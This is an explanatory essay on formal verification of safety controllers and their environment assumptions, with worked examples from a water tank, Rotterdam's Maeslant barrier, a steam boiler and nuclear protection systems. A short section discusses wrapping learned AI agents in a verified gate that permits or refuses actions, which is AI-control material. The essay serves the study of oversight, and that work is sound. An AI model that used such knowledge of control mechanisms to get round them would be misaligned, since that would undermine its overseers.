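# Verified safety controllers and their environment assumptions: can such guarantees bound a learned agent in an open-ended deployment?

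## What does it mean to prove a controller safe under assumptions?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program or circuit has a stated property. The proof covers every run that a mathematical model of the system permits, not just the runs someone has tested. The method suits controllers, the programs that read sensors and send commands to machinery such as pumps or brakes, because people wrote every rule in these programs and can translate the rules into a model.

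A controller's environment is everything it interacts with, including the physical plant, sensors, human operators and other software. The model has to describe this environment as well as the controller, and any restriction in that description is an environment assumption. For example, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) verified control software for the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, but their model allowed only a few water levels and left out some combinations of pump and valve failures. The guarantee consists of the property that engineers prove and the assumptions they prove it under. AI developers would like guarantees for systems that act among people, files and other programs, where nobody has a full description of the environment.

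### States, transitions and search

One example is a water tank with levels 0 to 5 that overflows at 5. In each step, either nothing or one unit of water flows in, and the pump removes two units if it is running. The controller's only rule is to run the pump when the level sensor reads 3 or more. We assume for now that the sensor is accurate, the pump works and the tank starts empty.

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, which here is the level. A transition is a possible step from one state to the next. Level 1 has two transitions, one back to level 1 in a dry step and one to level 2 in a wet step. The pump runs at level 3, so the transitions from there lead to levels 1 and 2. A state is reachable if some chain of transitions leads to it from the starting state.

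Model checking is an exhaustive automatic search of all reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, who review the method in *Model Checking*, proposed it with a colleague of Sifakis in the early 1980s. For the simplest properties it is ordinary graph search, which Tripakis (2019) describes in *Formal Verification*. The program keeps a queue of states to examine. It takes the first state from the queue, checks it against the property, finds every state that can follow it, and adds any new ones to the queue. If the model has finitely many states, the queue eventually empties, and the program has then examined every reachable state and no others.

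For the tank, the search starts at 0 and adds 1, then 2, then 3. From 3 it can reach only 1 and 2, which it has already visited, so it stops. Levels 4 and 5 exist in the model, but no path leads to them, which proves that the tank does not overflow. If the search had reached level 5, the program would have printed the path that led there, called a counterexample. Clarke remarks that some people use model checking just for this feature.

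The search takes time in proportion to the number of states and transitions, which can be very large. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, note that 100 yes-or-no variables, a small number in practice, can give 2^100 states, far more than a computer can store. One remedy is to handle whole sets of states at once as logical formulas. Emerson and colleagues report that this made it possible to check some systems with more than 10^20 states, and that later refinements raised the number past 10^120.

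Another remedy is abstraction, which replaces many real situations with one model state. Lee and Seshia's model of a pedestrian crossing has 188 states, mostly because it counts clock ticks. They want to show that the traffic light is never green while someone is crossing. If they remove the counter and let the light change at any moment, 4 states remain. The small model has every behaviour of the large one and some extra ones, such as a light that stays yellow forever. If no behaviour of the small model violates the property, then no behaviour of the large one does. Abstraction can produce false alarms, however, since a counterexample may depend on one of the extra behaviours.

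This argument works only for simplifications that add behaviours. If a modeller omits behaviours, for example by leaving out some sensor readings, a search that finds no violations no longer covers the real system, and someone has to argue separately that the omitted cases do not matter.

### Safety and liveness

"The tank never overflows" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that whenever the level reaches 3 it later falls below 3. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states σ and a property P as a set of runs. Write σ[i] for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if

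σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[i]β ∉ P.

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so it is never too late to satisfy P. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

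To check a safety property, the model checker searches for a reachable error state. No finite run can refute a liveness property, so for those it searches for a loop that the system could follow forever without the required event happening. Engineers usually want both kinds of property, because a useless controller can satisfy a safety property alone. For example, a controller that ran the pump at every step would prevent overflow but keep the tank empty.

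### The environment as part of the claim

In the tank model, every level has one transition for a dry step and one for a wet step, and the search follows both. The result therefore holds for any sequence of wet and dry steps, however likely each step is. Removing transitions from the environment never breaks a safety property that already holds, as Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues note in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023). A proof for one environment thus covers any more restricted version of it, which is why modellers let the environment do anything that the assumptions do not rule out.

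Developers cannot prove a controller safe if they leave its environment entirely unconstrained. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer) describes the "most general environment", which can perform any action at the interface in any order and can refuse any service the component needs. In the tank example, the sensor may show any number and the pump may fail at every step, so the tank can overflow. In the practice the paper describes, developers check the component in this environment first. If they judge the resulting counterexample unrealistic, they look for an assumption that excludes it and still fits the rest of the system, which often takes several attempts. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) explains more generally that no system behaves as intended in a "sufficiently hostile environment".

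The result has the form

C ∥ E ⊨ P,

which reads "controller C together with environment E satisfies P". The sign ∥ means that the two run side by side and take their shared actions together. E belongs to the claim as much as C does. Chen and Jiang (2021), in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, make the same point about software that controls physical devices: model checking supports its safety only under the conditions in the environment model.

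The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with a design flaw that led to fatal overdoses, shows how much a safety proof can depend on E. In the model by Meira-Góes and colleagues, E is a nurse who selects X-ray or electron mode, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and fires. P requires a part called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray. The model of the flawed machine satisfies P with this nurse. Meira-Góes and colleagues exposed the software bug by working out which departures from the nurse's routine the machine could tolerate and comparing them with those tolerated by another machine, the Therac-20.

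An assumption may also hold for a while and then fail. Abadi and Lamport therefore define the conditional guarantee step by step: for every n, if the environment satisfies E through step n, the system satisfies its guarantee P through step n+1. The weaker statement "if E, then P" would allow a system to violate P first, provided that the environment violated E later. Under the stepwise definition, the guarantee holds for one step longer than the assumption, and after that the proof implies nothing about the system's behavior.

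Sometimes another component can guarantee what a controller assumes. Abadi and Lamport consider two processes, each of which keeps its own output at 0 as long as the other's output is 0. Together they keep both outputs at 0 with no further assumption, because the first process to change its output would violate its guarantee while its assumption still held. This reasoning fails for liveness properties. If each process guarantees that its output will eventually become 1, provided that the other's does, both can satisfy their guarantees by copying each other's 0 forever. Assumptions are therefore easiest to combine when they are safety properties.

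### The tank under weaker assumptions

The first proof for the tank assumed an accurate sensor and a working pump. Neither assumption is realistic, so we next consider what happens when each is slightly wrong.

Suppose the sensor can read up to 1 too low. At level 3 it may show 2, so the pump stays off and the level can rise to 4. At level 4 it shows at least 3, so the pump runs and the level drops to 2 or 3. The highest level is 4, and the safety property still holds.

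Weakening an assumption can break one guarantee and leave another intact. For example, the sensor could be accurate again while the pump sometimes fails, removing no water in a step when the controller switches it on. We assume that it never fails two steps in a row, so the state must now record whether the pump failed in the last step as well as the level. At level 3 the pump may fail and the level may rise to 4. The pump must then work in the next step, and the level falls to 2 or 3, so the highest level is again 4. But the earlier liveness property no longer holds. If water flows in at every step and the pump fails every second time, the level alternates between 3 and 4 forever.

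With both weaknesses present, the search finds a counterexample. The level climbs to 3, but the sensor reads 2, so the pump stays off and the level rises to 4. The sensor now reads at least 3, so the controller switches the pump on, but the pump fails, another unit flows in, and the level reaches 5. No single event in this run breaks either assumption.

A sensor that reads 2 too low makes the tank overflow even if the pump has no fault. The sensor shows 1 at level 3 and 2 at level 4, so the pump never starts.

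| Sensor | Pump | Highest level | Safety property |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | always works | 3 | holds |
| up to 1 too low | always works | 4 | holds |
| true | never fails two steps running | 4 | holds |
| up to 1 too low | never fails two steps running | 5 | fails |
| up to 2 too low | always works | 5 | fails |

To keep this controller, an engineer needs to bound the sensor error and exclude a combination of failures. In the counterexample, the low reading comes one step before the pump failure, so assuming that the two never occur in the same step is not enough. Assuming that they never both occur in the same run would be enough. The engineer could instead change the controller so that the pump starts at a reading of 2 rather than 3. The tank then stays at 4 or below even with both weaknesses, and the engineer no longer has to exclude the combination. The proof alone gives no reason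 to prefer the exclusion over this change.

Meira-Góes and colleagues define a controller's robustness as the collection of maximal deviations it tolerates, each a set of transitions added to the environment. A single largest deviation would not be enough in general, because a controller may tolerate two deviations separately but fail under their union, as with the sensor and pump.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the weakest assumption under which a property holds, which describes exactly the environments in which the component is safe. For the tank, one can find this assumption by hand. The water can reach level 5 only from level 4, in a step when water flows in and the pump removes nothing. The original controller is therefore safe exactly when, at level 4, no water flows in during a step in which the sensor reads below 3 or the pump fails. This condition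 is awkward to use because it depends on the inflow, the sensor and the pump together. A limit on sensor error excludes some environments in which the controller would be safe, but a technician can test a sensor against it.

### Learned agents and open-ended deployments

The tank controller follows one rule that anyone can read, but a learned agent chooses actions using a trained model, such as a neural network, whose behaviour nobody wrote down as rules. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that this makes verification difficult, because logics for stating what an agent must never do already exist, but the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, is not known in advance. A proof that covers every policy an open-ended system might produce may be intractable, or possible only in a vacuous form. The paper instead proposes verifying a small mechanism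 around the agent, similar to a gate, a component that permits or refuses each action.

In an open-ended deployment, a system works in an environment whose possible situations nobody has listed in advance. An assistant that reads email, runs programs and visits websites for a company is one example. One response is to learn the environment model as well. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns the rules of small puzzle-like environments and proves, with the proof checker Lean, which situations are reachable under them. Lean guarantees that the proofs follow from the learned rules, but only further interaction can test whether the rules fit the environment.

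A verified component around a learned agent can guarantee a safety property P only under some assumption E about the environment. In an open-ended deployment, nobody can write down an E that is known to cover everything that may happen. How useful the guarantee is then depends on which restrictions on people, files and other programs someone can justify, check or enforce.

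## What was proved about the Maeslant barrier, and under which restrictions?

The Maeslant barrier stands in the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal that connects Rotterdam's harbour with the North Sea. It normally stays open for ships, and its two hollow walls rest in docks on either bank. Each wall is 210 metres long and 22 metres high, according to Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*. To close the canal, the control system fills the docks with water until the walls float, opens the dock doors, pushes the walls out and lets water into them until they sink onto a concrete base. To reopen it, the system pumps the water out of the walls and pulls them back. *Improving the reliability of the Maeslant barrier in the Delta21 configuration* (Sewberath-Misser, 2022) reports that the system starts levelling the water in the docks four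 hours before the walls move. The walls then need half an hour to reach their position and another hour to sink.

Software runs the whole procedure, but operators can overrule it. According to *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999), people fail about once in a thousand times at tasks as complex as deciding when to close the barrier and closing it, so the designers considered a computer safer.

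### BOS, BesW and BesL

The control software has three main parts. BOS, the decision and support system, decides when to close and open the barrier. It predicts the water levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht from measured levels, river discharge and wind data, and orders a closure if a prediction exceeds a limit of about 3 metres above the Dutch reference level. BesW turns these orders into commands for pumps, valves, doors and locks, and instructs BesL, which controls the locomobile, the machine that pushes and pulls the wall.

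Each bank has its own BesW and BesL. The northern BesW receives the orders from BOS and passes them to the southern one, and the two exchange measurements.

An order from BOS starts one phase of a closure, such as Open Door, Move Out or Submerge. The engineers call these phases processes. A process stays active until it meets its finishing condition or BesW receives a stop command, and only then can BesW start the next one. Each wall has 15 compartments, 13 of which can take in water (Ponsioen, 2023, *Investigation and development of a Digital Twin for the Maeslant barrier*). If these fill unevenly, the wall tilts, so BesW has to coordinate all their valves and pumps during Submerge. It should also keep working when some pumps fail.

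### From the design document to a model

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government agency that manages the barrier, plans to replace the control software. The barrier makes only one test closure a year. Interreg North Sea's *Rijkswaterstaat*, a web page on the agency's part in the European research project STORM_SAFE, lists the need for reliable software that nobody can test on the barrier itself. BesW is an obvious candidate for extra scrutiny, since Sewberath-Misser names BesW's unreliable software as one reason the barrier's failure probability was higher than intended.

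The agency's authoritative description of BesW is a design document with about 15,000 lines of low-level code for PLCs, industrial computers that run a control program in an endless loop. Tables in the document list the pump and valve settings for each compartment, which depend on the water levels, the tilt of the wall and the phase of the closure. Nobody had formally checked this document before Beers and colleagues translated it into a model of about 5,000 lines. Their model covers normal operation, the manual and test modes, and hardware failures.

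They wrote the model in mCRL2, a language for describing systems that interact through actions, which comes with tools for checking properties. An action can be a sensor reading that the controller receives or a command that it sends. The properties are formulas in the modal μ-calculus, a logic for stating which actions can or must follow others. Beers and colleagues illustrate the logic with a traffic light that must never turn red twice without turning green in between:

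`[true* . set_red . (!set_green)* . set_red] false`

The pattern in square brackets is any sequence of actions, followed by one set_red, any number of actions other than set_green, and another set_red. The formula requires "false" to hold after every run that matches this pattern. Since "false" never holds, the formula is satisfied only if no run of the model matches.

While building the model, Beers and colleagues found at least one fault in the design document. When pumps malfunction, BesW can have more pumps running than the electricity budget allows. The paper does not describe the events that lead to this, but a controller could make such a mistake if, for example, it started a replacement for a pump that had stopped moving water but still drew power. Similarly, Chaudron and colleagues report that in the 1990s the developers of BOS found more errors by writing the formal description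 than by analysing it afterwards.

Beers and colleagues also fixed some of the system's behaviour in their model, so the controller C in C ∥ E ⊨ P is a corrected version of the design. It is neither the program that runs at the barrier today nor the one that will replace it. They propose their model as the specification for any future BesW software, but the programmers would still have to show that their code follows the model.

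The model has 4.98 × 10^14 states. A program that visited a million states per second would need almost 16 years to get through them all, but the team checked each property within forty minutes, on a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory. This was possible because the tools combine the model with the formula for one property into a system of true-or-false equations, then remove variables that cannot affect the answer before solving it. A property of the dock door, for instance, may not depend on the ventilators.

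### The forty properties

Beers and colleagues checked 40 properties, which they took from the design document, their own understanding of how BesW should behave, and conversations with experts on the barrier. Of these, 36 held as first written, three held after rewording, and one was fundamentally wrong.

One property that held immediately was that trimming, the use of the outer compartments to keep the wall level, must not be active during Move Out. The formula has the same structure as the one for the traffic light. It describes a run in which Move Out becomes active and trimming starts before Move Out ends, and it requires that no run matches this description.

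Another of the 36 shows that a formula can be weaker than the sentence it stands for. In words, the requirement is that BesW changes a spring setting of the locomobile to a value called K2 during Submerge when the gap between the wall and the river bed is below 3.5 metres. The formula requires only that any spring setting BesW sends after measuring such a gap is K2, so a controller that never sent one would satisfy it. Beers and colleagues acknowledge the difference and defend the formula by saying that BesW changes the setting anyway. In the previous section's terms, the requirement in words has a liveness part, but the formula is a pure safety property.

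The properties that needed rewording had left out conditions. For example, the experts asked whether BesW opens the gates in the dock door when the water in the dock is below −2.4 metures during the process Reach Rest Level. The model checker found counterexamples, so the team added the conditions that the ball joint, on which the wall pivots, is in its lowered position and that the gates are not already open. The property then held. Model checking cannot determine whether BesW should also open the gates when the ball joint is raised, so the experts have to judge whether the new wording still expresses what they want.

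A second rewording changed the meaning more. The original property was that the process Equalise Level finishes if at least two gates are open. In the version that held, it finishes exactly when the dock and the river have the same level or a timer has expired. The process can thus finish while the levels still differ, which a reader who knew only its name would probably not expect.

The experts deliberately made the third property false to test whether verification would reveal the error. The property described when BesW fastens and loosens a catch on the dock door, but omitted the condition that the limit switches must show a closed door before BesW fastens the catch. Verification revealed the error, and the property held once the team added the condition.

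The team could not repair the last property, which required the dock pumps to stay off while BesL reports that the wall is badly positioned. After some discussion, they found that this function came from an earlier specification and was no longer in use. The model checker could show only that the model did not satisfy the property. People decided that the property was out of date. The model checker would have produced the same counterexample if someone had mistakenly dropped a necessary protection from the design.

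Thirty-six of the properties held immediately, but the model and some of the properties come from the same document, so they are likely to agree even where the document is wrong. This weakens the result as evidence for the design. The deliberately false property is better evidence that the method can find errors, although it was only one test.

### Water levels and failures

The guarantee covers a limited set of water levels. Beers and colleagues call the set representative, but their paper does not list its values. Leaving out the other levels is sound if BesW only compares levels with fixed thresholds and the set includes a case from every range the thresholds separate. For instance, the property of the catch has thresholds at differences of 0.70 and 1.00 metres between river and dock, so the set must include a difference below 0.70, one above 1.00 and one in between.

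Other rules at the barrier depend on smaller differences. If the river rises above the sea while the barrier is fully closed, BesW starts to refloat the wall to let river water out, as Sewberath-Misser explains. If the wall is still sinking, BesW does this only when the difference exceeds 5 centimetres. A difference of 3 centimetres therefore triggers refloating when the barrier is fully closed but not while the wall is sinking. If the model's levels were 10 centimetres apart, this difference would never occur, and an error in handling it would stay hidden. The model must also allow levels to jump, because standing waves called seiches can make the sea at the barrier rise or drop suddenly. The real water is not limited to a few levels, but a complete list of the comparisons in the control code, which Rijkswaterstaat could make from the design document, can justify restricting the model to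 them.

The restriction on failure combinations is harder to justify. Even with one pump and one valve in each of the 13 compartments, each either working or failed, there would be 2^26 combinations, or about 67 million. Beers and colleagues left out some combinations of failing pumps and valves, and their paper does not list them. BesW could have a fault that appears only under an omitted combination. The one fault they report in the design document occurs when pumps malfunction, so more faults in this part of the design would not be surprising.

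Such combinations can also prevent the barrier as a whole from closing. In Ponsioen's example, valves fail in two compartments and two pumps do not start. Maintenance and separate power supplies can make such a combination rare, but not impossible. The assumption is therefore a claim about probability, whereas the proof treats the combination as impossible.

A model in which each pump either works or doesn't would miss some failures, even if it included every combination. Ponsioen gives an example, based on data from a 2020 test closure, of a pump that moves half as much water as the others while using the same power. A controller that checks only whether the pump is running would not detect this. The paper does not make clear whether the BesW model includes such partial failures.

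Another approach makes no assumptions about the equipment. *STORM_SAFE Formal Methods* (Volk, Goorden and colleagues, 2026) presents an mCRL2 model of the Princess Marijke locks, a complex of two ship locks and a flood barrier on the Amsterdam-Rhine canal. The model contains only the controller. Gates, lights and sensors may do anything, including fail, much like the most general environment of Giannakopoulou and colleagues. The model is 400 lines long but has 1.6 × 10^18 states, about 3,000 times as many as the BesW model. The team verified all 53 requirements, in times from 4 minutes to 31 hours. These results suggest that Rijkswaterstaat could try relaxing some restrictions on BesW and accept longer runs, although the state count alone does not determine how long a check takes.

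Volk and colleagues found that a failed traffic light or water level sensor could prevent the flood barrier at the locks from closing. No controller can guarantee closure if the equipment may fail at any time, so they propose requiring instead that the barrier close with probability 0.9999 after an instruction to close. To prove this, they would need failure rates for the components, which are also assumptions about the environment.

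### Sensors, timers and messages

BesW uses complicated equations to compute some of its inputs from many sensors. The model omits these equations and includes only the values they might produce. If these values can vary freely, the proof covers how BesW reacts to a wrong value, but it does not cover errors in the equations. A property that holds for a measured value may also fail for the true one. For example, BesW can satisfy the property about the spring setting while the wall is closer to the river bed than the sensors indicate. Engineers would have to check the equations separately and calibrate the sensors against the actual water levels and wall position.

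The model also simplifies commands. The design document may require an output voltage to stay high for a certain time to operate a device, and it uses timers to control this. Beers and colleagues replace this sequence with a single action, which removes all these timers except the one for Equalise Level. The simplification could hide a signal that ends too early, or a new command that interrupts an unfinished one. Tests of the real devices can support the simplification. Engineers can also connect a real PLC to a simulated plant, as a STORM_SAFE team did for the Maertenssas sluice. Volk and colleagues report that the PLC had too little processing power and memory for the full system, so this test included only eight gates. They add that the team has yet to add and test several fault situations.

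The model also omits status messages, log messages and notifications to operators, so the verification would not detect a missing or false alarm. Such an error cannot affect the automatic commands as long as no control rule depends on a message, which someone can check in the code. It can still affect the barrier through the operators, who may overrule BOS or fail to because of what they see on their screens.

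Finally, Beers and colleagues reorganised one part of the design by separating instructions from BOS and those from human operators into two levels. This need not remove any behaviour, but it could have introduced accidental differences between the model and the design document. Comparing the two command by command would show whether it did.

### The orders that BOS may send

The design document allows BOS to order the wall to move out while the door of its dock is still closed. Beers and colleagues excluded such orders to limit the number of states. In their model, BOS sends only logical sequences of orders and, with small exceptions, keeps only one process active at a time. They kept rare but possible sequences, such as an order to close the door before it has fully opened.

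The proof does not cover how BesW responds to an illogical order, which a programming error in BOS could produce. BesW might ignore the order, or it might instruct BesL to push the wall against the closed door. BesW also takes orders from a manual interface and from a system that runs maintenance tests, but Beers and colleagues state the restriction only for BOS. Rijkswaterstaat would need to establish what the model assumes about the other two sources.

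The assumption would be safe if someone had proved that BOS sends only logical sequences, just as each of Abadi and Lamport's two processes guarantees what the other assumes. The company CMG did use formal methods when it developed BOS in the 1990s. Its engineers specified the functions of BOS in Z, a notation based on set theory, and modelled the interaction between processes in Promela, the input language of the model checker Spin. The project produced 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++ code.

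These methods had a more limited purpose than the BesW verification. The engineers used Spin to check standard properties, such as the absence of deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. They analysed the Z specifications by hand, apart from automatic checks of syntax and types. Chaudron and colleagues state that the project did not completely prove a single line of program code. A later study of one BOS component found discrepancies between the code and its specification.

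None of this work established the order of the commands. A module called the BOS script contains the rules for when and how to operate the barrier, and Goorden and colleagues found that the original developers had never formalised it. They could not tell from the documentation whether BOS may order the water in the docks to fall before it has finished rising.

Goorden and colleagues then tried supervisor synthesis on part of the script. Engineers describe what the components can do and what the system must satisfy, and a program computes a controller that meets all the requirements. With 19 component models and 95 requirements, the computation took a couple of seconds. One requirement permits BOS to open the dock doors only after the water in the docks has fully risen. A new BOS built this way could guarantee part of what the BesW proof assumes. For the unclear case, however, the component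 model excludes an early order to lower the water. Goorden and colleagues note that one could instead include the order in the model and forbid it with a requirement, which would make the controller responsible for preventing it.

Rijkswaterstaat could also change BesW so that it does not move the wall until the limit switches show that the door is open. Like the earlier pump start in the water tank, this would replace an assumption with a change to the controller. It would protect BesW against this order, whoever sent it. To prove this, the team would have to put the illogical orders back into the model, which would enlarge the state space.

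The model also omits the data protocol between BOS and BesW, so the proof does not cover lost, repeated or garbled messages. A repeated order could matter if it restarted a process that had already finished. The Spin checks from the 1990s provide some support here, since they included the part of BOS that controls the barrier's PLC. But they applied to the old system's design, so Rijkswaterstaat would need new checks if it changed the protocol along with the software.

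BesL is also part of BesW's environment. BesW relies on BesL's reports of the wall's position, so errors in BesL can affect the barrier even if BesW follows its specification exactly. In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher modelled BesL in mCRL2 from a document of over 500 pages and formulated 17 properties. The model includes faulty sensors but leaves out a few situations that made the state space too large. According to Beers and colleagues, some properties could not be checked for the same reason, and four were false because of errors in the functional description.

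### What outsiders can check

Rijkswaterstaat has declared the BesW model confidential for national security reasons. Beers and colleagues could publish a short fragment, the size of the model, the tool commands and a general account of the simplifications. Beers's master's thesis, which is public, contains all the formal properties and a partial description of the barrier.

Outsiders can therefore read the formulas and judge whether they express the right requirements. Anyone who knows the logic can find gaps like the one in the formula for the spring setting and look for important requirements missing from the 40. But outsiders cannot run the model checker themselves, compare the model with the design document, or learn from the paper which water levels and failure combinations the model includes. They have to rely on the team and on Rijkswaterstaat for the claim that the properties hold.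 Two of the paper's five authors are Rijkswaterstaat employees, and Rijkswaterstaat owned the computer that ran the checks.

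## How do engineers decide which failures and sensor values to leave out?

Other projects state their exclusions openly, unlike the published account of the Maeslant barrier, and some use a fixed procedure to work out which exclusions they need.

### The steam boiler

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried many specification methods on the same exercise, a controller for a steam boiler. Every five seconds the controller receives readings of the water level, the outflow of steam and the state of four pumps. It has to keep the water within safe limits by switching the pumps on and off, although any of the sensors or pumps may fail.

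*The experiments*, a web page about one verification tool, describes an attempt to check that the level stays between 150 and 850 in a tank that holds 1,000. The first setting allows no failures. The second allows one pump to fail for any length of time, and the third allows the same for the steam meter. In the last, the level meter may fail, but only for 20 seconds at a time and with at least 40 seconds between failures. The page shows how to choose assumptions, but it does not report which failures the controller can handle.

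Each setting lets only one kind of device fail. This keeps the model small, because most of its 63 discrete variables belong to the error-handling protocol and become constants if nothing fails. The time limit on the level meter also makes sense, because without a reading the controller has to estimate the level from the inflow and outflow, and the estimate becomes less certain with every cycle.

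Bishop, Bruns and Anderson had already worked on a very similar boiler in *Stepwise Development and Verification of a Boiler System Specification* (1993). They start with an ideal controller that has access to the true water level and shuts the boiler down if the level leaves a safe range. They then replace the true level with information a real controller could have. At each step they write down the assumptions needed for the boiler to stay safe.

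| Information the controller uses | Added assumption |
|---|---|
| true water level | none |
| reading from the level meter | the controller detects every failure of this meter |
| readings of level, steam and pumps | it detects every failure of these instruments, and the drain valve stays shut |
| the same readings, sent as messages | it detects every corrupted message |
| the same messages, processed by a computer that may fail | it detects every hardware failure |

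If the level meter fails, the controller calculates a range that must contain the true level. Suppose the level was between 490 and 510, the pumps have since added between 0 and 20 units, and between 5 and 15 units have left as steam. The level is now at least 490 + 0 − 15 = 475 and at most 510 + 20 − 5 = 525. The range has grown from 20 units to 50 in one cycle. When it extends beyond the safe limits, the controller shuts the boiler down, so a long failure stops production but does not cause an accident.

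Apart from the one about the drain valve, all these assumptions have the form

f ⇒ r,

where f means that a device has failed and r means that the controller has a report of the failure. Bishop and colleagues therefore exclude only undetected failures. At first they also assumed that no two devices fail at once, but when they looked through their finished proofs, they found that they had never used this assumption. The guarantee covers double and triple failures as long as the controller detects them all.

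The controller detects failures by checking that each reading is physically possible and that the new level equals the old level plus inflow minus outflow. If the levels do not match, it treats all three kinds of instrument as failed, since the check does not show which one is wrong. Bishop and colleagues admit that it is hard to estimate how often a failed device will produce inconsistent readings. For example, a meter stuck at zero appears to be working whenever zero is the expected value.

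In *Steam boiler control specification problem*, Leßke and Merz prove that their controller's calculated bounds contain the true values as long as its information about failures is accurate. The controller reports a sensor failure when a reading falls outside the range predicted from the previous cycle. But an error that grows slowly can stay inside this range, and the controller then bases its next prediction on the wrong reading. If the range allows 10 units of error in either direction and the sensor drifts by 2 units per cycle, the reading can be wrong by 100 units after 50 cycles, or about four minutes, without any alarm. The controller may even report a failure in a different device. Leßke and Merz conclude that the boiler does not supply enough independent information to detect sensor failures reliably.

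The controller therefore cannot on its own establish the assumption f ⇒ r. Bishop and colleagues recommend adding more level sensors, which would make the diagnosis depend less on a model of the boiler.

Bishop and colleagues also found failures that the original problem statement had overlooked. The statement has no category for a pump that will not switch off, although such a pump can raise the water to the upper limit when little steam is leaving. It also does not explain what keeps the drain valve shut. These omissions were not deliberate, and they came to light only when the team compared the statement with its own model of the plant.

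### Single failures in nuclear protection systems

Nuclear plants have the extra sensors that the boiler lacks. A reactor protection system starts a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor, when measurements leave their permitted range. *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking* (Pakonen and Buzhinsky, 2019) models a partly fictitious system based on a reactor design proposed for the United States. The system has four divisions in separate buildings. Each division takes its own measurements and sends its results to all four. Each then decides whether to act by taking a vote of the results it receives.

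Finnish rules require such a system to work even if any single component fails, along with anything else that failure disables. For instance, if a ventilation fault disables several computers, the system has to cope with losing all of them.

Computing limits are another reason to study single failures. VTT, the Finnish research centre where Pakonen works, regularly checks control logic with 10^20 or more reachable states, but those models leave out hardware failures. Earlier studies that included failures typically used models with about a million states or heavily simplified the design.

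Pakonen and Buzhinsky keep the detailed design and simplify the failures instead. They model one voting unit and assume that it works, since a result for one healthy unit also holds for the identical units in other divisions. They then let failures occur in just one of the other divisions, and it does not matter which, because the vote treats all divisions alike. They replace every signal from the failing division with an arbitrary value that can change at each step and may or may not be flagged as faulty.

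In the model, any set of components in the failing division can fail, in any order, with or without detection. Some of the resulting behaviour is unrealistic, but the extra behaviour can only cause false alarms. The model leaves out failures that affect two divisions at once.

The software model without failures has 7.3 × 10^31 reachable states. Pakonen and Buzhinsky checked 13 requirements, for example that the system responds when it should and never starts a safety function without a reason. They used exhaustive search and also bounded model checking, which looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, here about 20. Both methods can handle nine of the requirements, with these total times:

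| Model includes | Exhaustive search | Bounded search |
|---|---|---|
| neither failures nor delays | 3 seconds | 98 seconds |
| failures | 38 seconds | about 7 hours |
| message delays | unfinished after 8 hours | 117 seconds |
| failures and delays | unfinished after 8 hours | 138 seconds |

The exhaustive search could handle models with failures alone, but it could not finish once message delays between the computers were added. The bounded search finished, but it does not prove that longer runs are safe. It also cannot check the other four requirements, which state that certain outputs can always change again, so these remained unresolved for the models with delays.

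Buzhinsky and Pakonen's larger study, *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (2019), linked the protection system to two others. One inserts the control rods in steps to prevent an emergency, and the other decides which system's commands take priority. Such links matter because 17% of the design problems that VTT had found in real projects involved several systems.

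Buzhinsky and Pakonen also verified the symmetry that lets them assume one particular division fails instead of checking each in turn. They ran two copies of a voting unit, rearranged the inputs of one, and checked that the outputs always agreed. Checking all 23 possible rearrangements of the four divisions took seconds. With three linked systems, the divisions are no longer all interchangeable, so they worked out by hand which failing division would have the worst consequences. A mistake in that reasoning would leave a case out of the proof.

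Their results show that with all equipment healthy, the protection system shuts the reactor down only if at least two divisions measure excessive values. If one division has failed, an excessive value in a single healthy division can be enough, but the failed division still cannot cause a shutdown alone. The bounded search finished every check it could handle within ten minutes, while the exhaustive search often failed to finish when the model included delays. The longest counterexample the bounded search found had 14 steps, which is some evidence that its limit of about 20 steps was high enough.

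Neither study covers common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several divisions. Plants have backup systems for these failures that use a different technology or come from a different supplier. Buzhinsky and Pakonen describe an earlier VTT study that let the analyst set the number of single and common-cause failures. The units in that study were much simpler and had no memory, and the model checker could verify only the simplest kind of property.

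### How rare are double failures?

Engineers usually justify leaving out double failures by arguing that they are very rare. Suppose each of two components is out of order with probability 10^-3 when the system needs it. If the failures are independent, both are out of order with probability 10^-6.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each component's failures has a cause that disables both. If p is the probability that one component is out of order, the probability that both are is about

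βp + (1 − β)²p².

The first term is the probability of a failure with a shared cause, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With p = 10^-3 and β = 0.05, the result is about 5 × 10^-5, or 50 times the original estimate. With β = 0.4 it is about 4 × 10^-4, or 400 times. These values of β are only examples, but even β = 0.001 doubles the original estimate. To defend a figure near 10^-6, an engineer would need evidence that far fewer than one failure in a thousand has a shared cause. This would be especially hard for two copies of the same program, since both will make the same mistake if they receive the same input.

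The estimate of 10^-6 also applies to only one particular pair of devices, but a system with 13 pumps and 13 valves has 325 pairs. If each device is out of order with probability 10^-3, the probability that two or more are out of order at once is about 3 × 10^-4, even if all failures are independent.

The probability that two parts are broken at once also depends on how long failures last. Suppose a valve breaks with probability 10^-3 in any given month, but engineers discover this only at a yearly test. Six months after the test, the valve is broken with probability 0.006, and two such valves are both broken with probability 3.6 × 10^-5. Squaring the monthly figure would again give 10^-6.

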